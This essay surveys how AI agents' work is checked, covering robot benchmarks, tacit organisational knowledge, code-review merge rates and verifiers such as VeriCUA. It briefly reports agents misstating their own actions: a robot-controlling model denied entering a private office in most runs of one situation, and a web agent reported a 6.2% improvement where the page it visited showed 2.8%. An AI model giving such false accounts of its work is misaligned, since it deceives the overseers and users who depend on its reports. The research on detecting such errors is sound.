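*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at brushing rubbish into a dustpan.

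The model also controlled a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall workflow. The success rate was 96%.

That figure comes from Google DeepMind, which did not disclose the number of trials or how long they lasted. It is unclear whether a person, a sensor or the tracking model counted the successes. If the tracking model did, its false passes would have raised the score. It is also unclear what counts as one success. If the 96% refers to single brackets and the errors are independent, a container of ten would be completely right only about two times in three. A worker on the line would notice a missing bracket when reaching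 for it.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) has more explicit criteria, but it simulated the robot and its surroundings. General-purpose language models controlled a humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice attempts, then ten scored attempts in new rooms, for which it could keep its notes and code. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

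Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and Astra had perfect scores on the tasks that involved playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The loading tasks were much harder. Across 90 attempts at the dishwasher task, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

An attempt at making filter coffee succeeded if at least 150 ml of water went through the dripper and no more than 5% was spilled. A simulator tracks such quantities exactly, so a program presumably judged the results. In a real kitchen, a person would seldom care whether 4% or 6% had been spilled, but a robot would need a scale or a measuring jug to measure the difference.

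Robots also depend on checks during the task. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulation in which researchers removed feedback on how far each movement had missed its target. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 33 to 58 minutes. The robot needed about twice as many decisions because it detected its mistakes late.

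These abilities are changing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from a quarter three months earlier.

### Laboratories and field sites

A laboratory technician makes many checks without planning to. While filling a row of tubes, she notices that one pipette tip holds less liquid than its neighbours or contains a bubble. She hears a centrifuge begin to rattle and sees that a freezer door has not closed. On a building site, an electrician smells hot plastic on the way to another job. No one writes these checks into the procedure, so an agent that follows the procedure exactly may collect no evidence about them.

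Gemini Robotics 2.5 was also tested on pipetting, but moving the liquid is a different skill from checking that the right amount moved. An instrument can do that check better than a person or a camera. A tenth of a millilitre of water weighs a tenth of a gram, so a sensitive balance can detect a 2% shortfall that no one would see. The agent needs access to the balance, and someone or something has to put the tube on it.

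Existing instruments are becoming easier for robots to read. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, April 2026) introduced a model that can read the needle on a pressure gauge. Google DeepMind, in a passage quoted by HumanProgress, says the idea came from its work with the robot maker Boston Dynamics and that the model can also read sight glasses, the small windows that show the level of liquid in a tank. To check the valve, a robot with this ability could read a gauge further along the pipe. If someone opens a tap and the pressure there drops without recovering, the valve is probably shut.

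Other physical checks are slow for both people and agents, so they do not contribute to the gap between them. A lab may have to let bacteria grow overnight to find out whether a sample was contaminated, and a homeowner has to wait through a winter to find out whether a repaired roof will survive it.

### People and robots as an agent's sensors

An agent that cannot reach the valve can ask the tenant, but the reply then needs checking. In the invented example, the tenants were right about 950 of 1,000 valves. Suppose the agent also asks for photos and reads them perfectly, and no good valve fails the check. If the photos expose 30 of the 50 faulty valves, 950 of the remaining 970 are shut, or 98%. If the agent instead asks for live video of the machine trying to fill, and this exposes 45 of the 50, the figure rises to 99.5%.

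The request should be hard to answer carelessly. If asked "Is the valve shut?", the tenant can say yes without looking. A video that follows the hose from the machine to the valve shows that the tenant has found the right valve, and moving the lever on camera rules out an old photo. Each extra demand takes more of the tenant's time, so a ten-second check can turn into several minutes of filming and waiting.

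Robot research already relies on people in this way, although researchers rather than agents recruit them. Navasardyan and colleagues describe several arrangements. In ArmnetBench, an operator beside the robot marks each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed. In RoboArena, people at seven institutions compare robot systems without knowing which is which. In ManipulationNet, a central committee verifies every performance a laboratory submits. For *FailBench* itself, the researchers inspected about a quarter of the recordings by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

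A robot can also go and look, but its report is no more certain to be true. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations designed to provoke failures. The models often misunderstood their surroundings. In 62 of 100 runs of one situation, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. When the researchers described the same six situations in text, the models were nearly always honest. A letting agency that sent a robot to inspect the valve would need the robot's camera recording as well as its report.

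## Checking against what an organisation knows but has not written down

Someone who has worked at an organisation for years can often reject a document in seconds because it does not fit the way the organisation works. An agent can read every word of the same document, but the facts that make it right or wrong may be in a colleague's memory, in a phone call nobody noted, or in a folder the agent is not allowed to open. Better cameras and instruments do not give the agent access to these facts.

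### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi based *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how. Polanyi considered the objection that a witness could put together a face from police collections of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He replied that the witness still has to match the pictures to the face she remembers, and cannot say how she does that.

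In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about a kind of knowledge that people can put into words, which he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo ships and an estate agent who knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. Such knowledge is scattered among many people and quickly goes out of date, so Hayek argued that a central planner working from statistics could never make full use of it. He was writing about whole economies, but an agent working from a company's shared files is in a similar position to the planner.

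In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expense of moving it to a particular place, in a form that a particular person there can use. The expense can be high because nobody can put the knowledge into words, the problem requires a great deal of it, the recipient lacks the background to use it, or its owner restricts access. When information is very sticky, people tend to solve the problem where the information already is. If the information is split between two places, the work goes back and forth between them.

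Stickiness, the difficulty of transferring knowledge, is therefore one reason it takes effort to get the information needed for a reliable verdict. A long-serving colleague is mostly spared that effort because she learned the information years ago while doing her job.

### A report that meets its brief

Suppose a company that maintains lifts briefs an agent to write a four-page annual service report for a hospital, covering breakdowns, costs and recommendations. The agent takes the approver's name from the company's sign-off policy and the product names from its catalogue. Because costs have risen, it recommends a higher call-out fee. Marta, who has worked at the company for 19 years, looks at the first page and sends the report back.

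| What Marta notices | What is wrong | Where the knowledge is |
|---|---|---|
| The finance director is the approver | The head of service has approved hospital reports since the spring | People heard it at a meeting, and nobody updated the policy |
| The report calls the alarm system "LiftGuard" | The company retired that name after a legal dispute | A legal memo that the agent may not open |
| The call-out fee goes up | The account manager promised the hospital no increase until its new wing opens | A phone call last year, with no notes |
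| The opening paragraph | It will annoy this client | Marta can tell, but can't say exactly why |

The agent reviewed the report before sending it and found nothing wrong. It checked the approver against the policy and the product name against the catalogue, and both matched. It recalculated the new fee and got the same figure. These checks were bound to pass, because the agent had written the report from the same documents. A second model with the same files would probably have approved it too.

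A clean review can still be good evidence about other faults. Suppose 30 of 100 such reports contradict the company's files, 20 break a rule that isn't in the files, and the two problems occur independently. The agent's review catches 27 of the 30 contradictions. Of the 73 reports that pass, only 3 (4%) still contradict the files, but about 20% still break an unrecorded rule, the same share as before the review. A clean review therefore justifies more confidence only about the faults that the agent can detect from its files.

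If Marta corrected the report herself and sent it to the hospital, the agent would get no feedback and would name the finance director again next year.

### Matching the remedy to the case

Nobody can state what is wrong with the opening paragraph, so asking Marta for a rule would probably produce something vague, such as "be more tactful". It would be better to show her three versions and let her choose, just as Polanyi's witness could recognise a nose she could not have described. With enough choices, a model might learn the pattern without anyone putting it into words. Language models learned to write idiomatic English mainly from examples, and few native speakers can explain the rules they follow. But a company may write only a few reports a year for each client, which would give the model few choices to learn from.

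The new approver and the promise to the hospital are easy to state, but nobody has recorded them. The agent should ask about such facts, and someone should write down the answer with a date so that others can tell when it may have expired. But the agent has to ask the right person, and it doesn't know that there was a promise. It can still find out by asking a general question, such as asking the account manager whether anything limits what the report can recommend.

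Someone has already written a memo explaining why the company dropped "LiftGuard", so interviewing Marta about it would waste her time and might reveal something confidential. The company could give the agent access to the memo. If the memo has to stay private, a lawyer or a program with access could answer a narrower question, such as whether the name is still in use.

The wrong remedy can take a lot of work and still not fix the fault. Giving the agent access to every folder would not reveal a promise made by phone, and a long interview with Marta might not turn up a legal memo she has never read.

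Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes an attempt to recover unrecorded rules from old software. A customer had 150 modules written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. An agent wrote more than 2,500 words of documentation for one module in five minutes. The customer's experts skimmed the first 10 to 20 lines and said it looked good. According to the article, the facts that are easiest for an expert to confirm are usually the easiest for a model to get right, so the experts' skim was weak evidence that the rest was correct.

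The article recommends splitting the documentation into separate business rules and having an expert confirm or correct each one. This gives more specific feedback than a general approval, but the list won't include rules that the agent missed. To find those, Microsoft suggests comparing the documentation with logs of what the software does in daily use, which can reveal undocumented behaviour. This is a practitioner's advice and not an experimental result.

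### Passing the tests and being accepted

Software offers the clearest evidence that passing written tests is not the same as satisfying insiders. Open-source projects often have automated tests, but a change is merged only if a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project's code, approves it.

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the developers' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

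| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The researchers estimated that the patches that passed would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough estimates from a small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

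The result is limited evidence about unwritten standards, because METR chose projects that discuss everything in public and document their rules well, and concluded that none of the tasks required private knowledge. The tests didn't measure documentation, but an agent that forgets to write it has usually neglected a standard it could have read.

One task, which asked for a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji, comes closer to involving an insider's standard. The agent's version checks the type of each input and reports an error if it is wrong, while the developers' version has no such checks. The instructions don't mention type checks, and the tests don't cover them. To judge the checks, a reviewer has to know how the project's developers normally write such functions, although an agent could try to work that out from neighbouring code.

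In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches addressed 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades patches with automated tests. Of the patches, 265 had passed and 31 had failed.

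The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for inconsistency among reviewers:

**Adjusted merge rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68**

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore has an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' merge rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

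The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed ordinary bugs. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, and knowledge of the project matters most for judging these. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but more that fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

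The agents' task was harder than ordinary work in that each had a single attempt, while a human developer can normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The review was also lenient, however, because the maintainers ignored missing tests. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now far behind the best models.

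Tests can also reject work that insiders would accept. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that developers often write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR's maintainers reviewed agent patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. SWE-bench Verified had already been screened for this problem, so tests may reject valid patches more often elsewhere.

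### Agents in the office

Most office work has no equivalent of a test suite. Epoch AI, a research group, evaluated agents on its own work using the standards it applies to its staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks required the models to gather context and use tools as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

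Newer models did not close the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Another benchmark, ORGWorld, puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which they must follow an organisation's rules while their responsibilities change. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. A simulation's designers can score only the rules they thought to specify, so the results are better evidence about how well agents find and follow known rules than about how they handle rules nobody has stated.

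These scores also don't separate missing context from missing skill. An agent may produce a poor graphic because it doesn't know the house style or because it is bad at design. A company could tell the two apart by giving the same agent the same tasks twice, once with only the brief and once with the relevant messages, past work and answers from a colleague. Any improvement would show how much the missing context mattered.

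### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did vary the context. It tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The standard belongs to a field rather than one organisation, and much of it resembles the tacit knowledge Polanyi described. Researchers can give reasons for liking a proposal, but no formula combines those reasons into a verdict.

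Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

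To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared that researcher's preference with the scores of others who had not taken part in the same discussion. They agreed 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate model, matched the preferred proposal on 60% of the 92 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. Every other model was within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents.

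Some of the difficulty came from the models failing to apply a written instruction, rather than from a lack of unwritten knowledge. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

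Written instructions did seem to help Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 46% to 60% with them. Examples of the researchers' past verdicts had less consistent effects. Adding them to the instructions barely changed Fable 5's accuracy, at 59%, but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48% to 54% and lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Differences of this size could be due to chance. The models' explanations suggest that they used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to favour. An agent given Marta's past choices could go wrong by learning similar shortcuts.

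In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the comparison with people is also flawed, because the researchers could discuss their verdicts before settling on them and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader doubted that ten minutes per proposal was enough for a considered opinion, or that a model without web search could form one.

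This kind of judgement is slow. Each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals for five questions and another 60 minutes discussing them. With four researchers per question, the total came to 90 hours of expert time for 92 usable comparisons, or about an hour per comparison. Marta can reject a report in seconds because she only has to notice one broken promise. Judging a research proposal takes longer because it requires predicting whether the work will succeed and matter.

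### When insiders are wrong

An insider's verdict is not always a reliable standard. METR's maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches that their own projects had accepted. They still rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being ready on average, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. The safety researchers disagreed much more at first, agreeing with each other on only 53% of comparisons before discussion, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not raise this figure, and agreement reached 68% only among verdicts that a researcher still held with strong confidence afterwards.

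Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 17% of those disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. An agent could help with both, for instance by quoting the passage or finding the earlier paper. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. A model whose answers to those questions perfectly matched one researcher's would still not match another's.

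Insiders may also defend a habit that no longer serves a purpose. METR suggests that conventions for documentation and formatting might matter less once AI does more of the programming, since many of them exist to help people read the code. It thinks this somewhat unlikely, because such conventions also help large projects grow. So when a maintainer rejects a patch for its style, the rejection alone doesn't show whether the style matters to the project or is just the maintainer's preference.

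Marta could be wrong as well. She remembers the promise not to raise the hospital's fee until the new wing opens, but she may not know that it opened in June. An agent that had read the hospital's website would know, and its recommendation would be right after all.

An agent with access to every message, contract and service record might eventually know more about a company than any one employee does. Nobody at the company has time to read all of those records, and Hayek's argument applies to employees too, since each sees only a small part of the whole. Such an agent could find the email in which the head of service first signed off a hospital report, or notice that two departments had promised the same engineer to different clients.

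But more reading would not settle everything. The sign-off policy and the email name different approvers, and the agent has to work out which is current. According to Microsoft's article, models can also lose track of material in the middle of a very long input. Some knowledge never reaches the records, partly because people choose to keep it out. Colleagues who know that an agent reads every message may save their more candid remarks about a client for the phone.

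## Which differences shrink as AI improves

By definition, a better model can remove a perception limit without outside help, but an access limit or an unwritten standard lasts until someone supplies the missing information. If that holds in practice, predicting whether a gap between people and agents will last requires knowing its cause. Results from 2026 mostly support this, although better models can find more of the missing information themselves than the definitions suggest.

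### Puzzles for children

In January 2026, basic vision looked like a lasting weakness of AI models. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 picture puzzles that need very little language, based on children's textbooks and standard vision tests. Adults averaged 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. In a pilot study, six-year-olds outscored Gemini 3 Pro by about 20 points.

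| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an object to its shadow | 100% | 54% | 22% |
| Count identical patterns | 93% | 61% | 26% |
| Follow lines through a tangle | 90% | 13% | 32% |
| Find the odd one out | 88% | 56% | 9% |
| Find two that are the same | 80% | 15% | 9% |

Scores rose quickly. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B and 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, which is the same size. Alibaba (2026) announced the flagship of the Qwen3.8 generation in August. When Qwen3.8-27B could also write and run code, it scored 85.6%. NVIDIA lists 85.7% for Kimi K3 with Python, a figure supplied by a partner. The two scores with code close about four fifths of the original gap between Gemini 3 Pro and adults.

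Code probably helps because it works on the pixels directly. A program can enlarge a corner of the picture, subtract one shape from another or follow a line by its colour, so the model can recover details it lost when processing the image. But the model still has to choose the right things to measure. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B scored almost the same without code, but code raised the score of Qwen3.7-Plus by only 6 points, compared with 20 for the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

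Some of the rise may come from practice on this type of puzzle. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 similar puzzles to study the effect of training, and any developer could do the same. Kimi K3's results on other pictures are also much weaker. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3*, a comparison by the computer vision company Roboflow, it scored 46% at counting and 52% at detecting objects, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72% and 67%. Kimi K3 averaged less than ten seconds per picture, so it probably had little or no time to write and run code.

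### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which the player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. Leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a second setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

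In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second setup also preserves its reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. At low reasoning effort, this change alone raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. The best run in the second setup was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The standard results alone would not have revealed that the failures came largely from the software around the model.

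ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had expected people to need fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public to set a baseline. In the second setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

### Why solving these puzzles is easier than checking work

Both benchmarks test solving rather than verification. A BabyVision puzzle specifies what to look for and always has an answer, whereas a verifier looking at a web page doesn't know whether there is any fault to find. BabyVision has no equivalent of a page without faults, so a model that sees faults everywhere would not lose points. In ARC-AGI-3, the game reliably registers when the agent has finished a level. In most other work, the agent would have to judge that for itself.

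The games also leave out much of what makes ordinary games hard to test. They wait for the player's next move, so slow reactions don't matter, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Better vision and exploration should still help an agent check its work, but neither score measures how much. The leading models of late 2026 still did poorly at finding faults on phone screens. However, training on labelled faults greatly improved the small screen-critic model, so visual checking can also improve when developers train for it directly.

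### Looking for evidence beyond the screen

A sharper eye doesn't help if the evidence is somewhere else. A computer-use agent operates software through its screen, as a person would, and its final screenshot can show a finished document that the agent never saved. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier that searches for such evidence after the agent has stopped. It works as follows:

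1. The verifier inspects the machine to learn which apps, folders and databases it contains.
2. It turns the user's instruction into a rubric, which is a list of requirements it can check separately. Hard requirements are necessary for success and soft ones are not. "Take one video" becomes a hard requirement for exactly one new video.
3. It chooses a check for each unsettled requirement, such as taking a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. The result helps it choose the next check.
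4. It labels each finding by its source. A saved file is evidence of the result. The agent's message that it has finished is only a claim, which can suggest where to look but can't establish that a requirement is met.
5. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. One confirmation from stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met, while marking it as unmet takes two separate checks that refute it. The run passes if every hard requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. In all other cases the verifier abstains.

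In one test, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler verifiers approved the run, but VeriCUA checked the phone's media store and found the extra clips.

The first step, inspecting the application, matters most with unfamiliar software. Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a verifier that skips this step and writes a single checking program for each task. On a benchmark of scientific software, some of those programs looked for data in the wrong places. That verifier wrongly passed 21.7% of the failed runs, compared with 5.4% for VeriCUA.

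On the original OSWorld benchmark, the researchers also compared VeriCUA with a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The one-look judge passed 27.9% of the failed runs. VeriCUA passed 13.9% and reached a decision on 78% of all runs. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Runs | Verdict | One-look judge | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 successes | Passed | 120 | 114 |
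| | Rejected | 40 | 4 |
| | Undecided | 0 | 42 |
| 201 failures | Passed | 56 | 28 |
| | Rejected | 145 | 136 |
| | Undecided | 0 | 37 |

VeriCUA passed half as many failed runs as the simpler judge because it left doubtful runs undecided. It did not reject more of the failures, and it almost never rejected a success. The 79 undecided runs still need a verdict, perhaps from a person.

Its real error rate may be lower. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of the 28 false passes were successes that OSWorld's grading program wrongly marked as failures. The same mistakes would have counted against the one-look judge, so they are little help in deciding which verifier is better.

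### Better access or a better model?

A test on Android phone tasks measured separately the effects of access to files and databases and of a stronger model. With only the screen, VeriCUA's verdicts were right 77.0% of the time, counting undecided runs as rejections. Adding access to files and databases raised this to 90.5% and increased the share of runs it could decide from 45% to 82%. Then replacing Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro added only 1.4 points, or one run in a sample of about 74. Also testing the stronger model with the screen alone would have made the comparison cleaner.

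The results were different on 284 difficult recordings of agents at work. VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the same model making one call, but Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7% in one call. A stronger model can make up for a less thorough search when all the available evidence is already in the recording, but it can't make up for a file missing from the recording.

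The additional evidence takes more computing. A check on the phone tasks took 97 seconds and about 39,000 tokens, the fragments of text or images that a model processes. The verifier that wrote one program took 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens. On one set of recordings, VeriCUA needed about ten times as many tokens as three simpler judges combined. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend it for choosing training data and assigning rewards, rather than for use while someone is waiting.

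VeriCUA also had unusually good access. On the phone tasks, it could read all the data that the benchmark's grading program could read, and it could restore the phone to the exact state the agent had left it in. A company can arrange this on its own machines but not on an airline's booking system, and no computer file records whether the valve behind a washing machine is shut.

Still, some apparent access limits are really due to a lack of skill. For example, the automated judge of freelance work had the files but often lacked the skill to inspect them. This kind of limit is shrinking. Qwen reports that Qwen3.6-27B completed 63.9% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld and Qwen3.8-27B completed 84.3%. Robots are also improving quickly, and a robot that can reach behind the washing machine removes an access limit that a language model alone could not.

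### A verifier that agrees with people

Websites rarely let outsiders inspect their databases, so a verifier of web tasks usually has to work from a recording. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which is designed to extract as much information as possible from a recording. A long recording may contain dozens of screenshots. Older verifiers either gave a model all the screenshots at once, so that it could overlook the important one, or kept only a few and risked discarding it.

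The Universal Verifier writes its rubric before seeing what the agent did, because early versions that wrote and scored the rubric together tended to choose criteria the agent had already satisfied. The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant few for each criterion separately. It also scores the run twice, once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, because a difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. In one run, the agent reported that a captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had visited gave 2.8%.

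To measure agreement, Rosset and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On 106 recorded web tasks, the verifier's kappa with people was 0.58, and people's kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57. The verifier passed 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. Judging from the published figures, there were only about 17 successes, so the 31% is based on roughly five runs. On a separate set of 140 recordings, the verifier passed 1% of the failures and rejected 32% of the successes.

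The verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, but that does not make it as good as a careful expert, because the human verdicts contained mistakes too. When the annotators read the verifier's reasoning, they changed about one in six of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator gave it credit because it had set all the right filters, but the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the same results. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier too readily, but in this case anyone could confirm that the cheaper car was listed. An agent reviewing a long recording can therefore notice faults that a person misses.

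An expert took three weeks and 32 experiments to build the verifier, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions. It makes 65 model calls for a typical recording with 47 screenshots. A stronger model was no substitute for this work. Rosset and colleagues upgraded WebVoyager's verifier, an older design, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. On the set of 140 recordings, the share of failures it wrongly passed fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it wrongly rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

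They also asked an AI agent using Claude Opus 4.6 to write the instructions from scratch. In about a day, it reached 70% of the expert's level of agreement with people. It mostly made small adjustments to fix individual errors, while the expert drew general lessons from them, such as the need to separate nitpicks from critical failures. But when the agent started from the expert's finished version, it improved on it. AI can therefore already help build verifiers faster, although in this case the most valuable ideas came from a person.

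### What remains a matter of people's wishes

Even after reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators disagreed about whether 18 of the 106 tasks had succeeded. They had the same instructions and recordings, so missing evidence can't explain all of their disagreement. A verifier cannot agree with two people who want different things from the same result.

Rosset and colleagues had to decide what a typical user would accept as success. They assumed that most people who ask for a restaurant table through the booking site Resy mainly want the table, and would not mind if the agent booked it through OpenTable. They also assumed that people would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty they hadn't requested.

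Suppose Ana makes the Resy request. More data could show the agent that most diners don't care which site they use. With memory, it could recall that Ana complained the last time it switched sites, because she collects rewards on Resy. With permission to read her account, it could see that she is one booking short of a free meal. Each of these would make the agent's verdict more reliable without requiring a cleverer model.

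But suppose the only table on Resy is at 9:30 and OpenTable has one at 7:00. Ana may not have thought about whether she would give up the free meal for an earlier dinner. A good model might predict her choice correctly nine times out of ten. In the tenth case, the agent is wrong only because Ana prefers the other table, which it can learn by asking her.

Even an agent that perfectly predicts a person's decision sometimes still has to ask for it. A manager who has to approve a budget is responsible for it, so an agent that knows she would approve it still needs her approval. Asking early doesn't always produce a final answer, because someone may choose a paint colour from a sample and dislike it once it covers the wall.

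The other parts of an unwritten standard vary in how easily models can learn them. Models learn public conventions from training data, which may be why they knew Google's design rules so much better than Honor's. Someone has to write private facts down for the model or give it access to them. General ability does not seem to supply them, since the newest models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees, although lack of skill may account for some of that shortfall.

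### Are all such gaps temporary?

On one view, all these gaps are temporary, and people who call any of them persistent are repeating an old mistake. BabyVision seemed to reveal a basic defect in how models see, but much of the gap closed within months. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 thought carefully about which human advantage would last, and they chose wrongly. Missing access is often just a matter of money, because a company can install a flow meter or open a database when the savings justify it. A company will also write down its rules once an agent needs them.

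Developers are also training models on a much wider range of work. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields at once and reports consistent gains in every one. If AI agents help build the verifiers for such training, the remaining gaps could close faster than the earlier ones.

The opposing view is that new gaps keep appearing because agents keep taking on new work. Once an agent's spreadsheets are reliable, people stop checking them and start asking it to negotiate with suppliers. At first nobody has recorded how such negotiations turn out, so they can become a new gap. Training in hundreds of fields doesn't remove this problem, since somebody has to build a way of scoring the work in each one. New benchmarks keep appearing too. ARC-AGI-3 is the third in its series, and ARC Prize is already considering what the next one should test.

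These views are compatible, because one concerns each gap and the other concerns the total. Let B be the number of kinds of task in which an agent has a blind spot, c the share of those that people fix each year, and n the number of new ones that arrive with new work. Then:

**B next year = (1 − c) × B + n**

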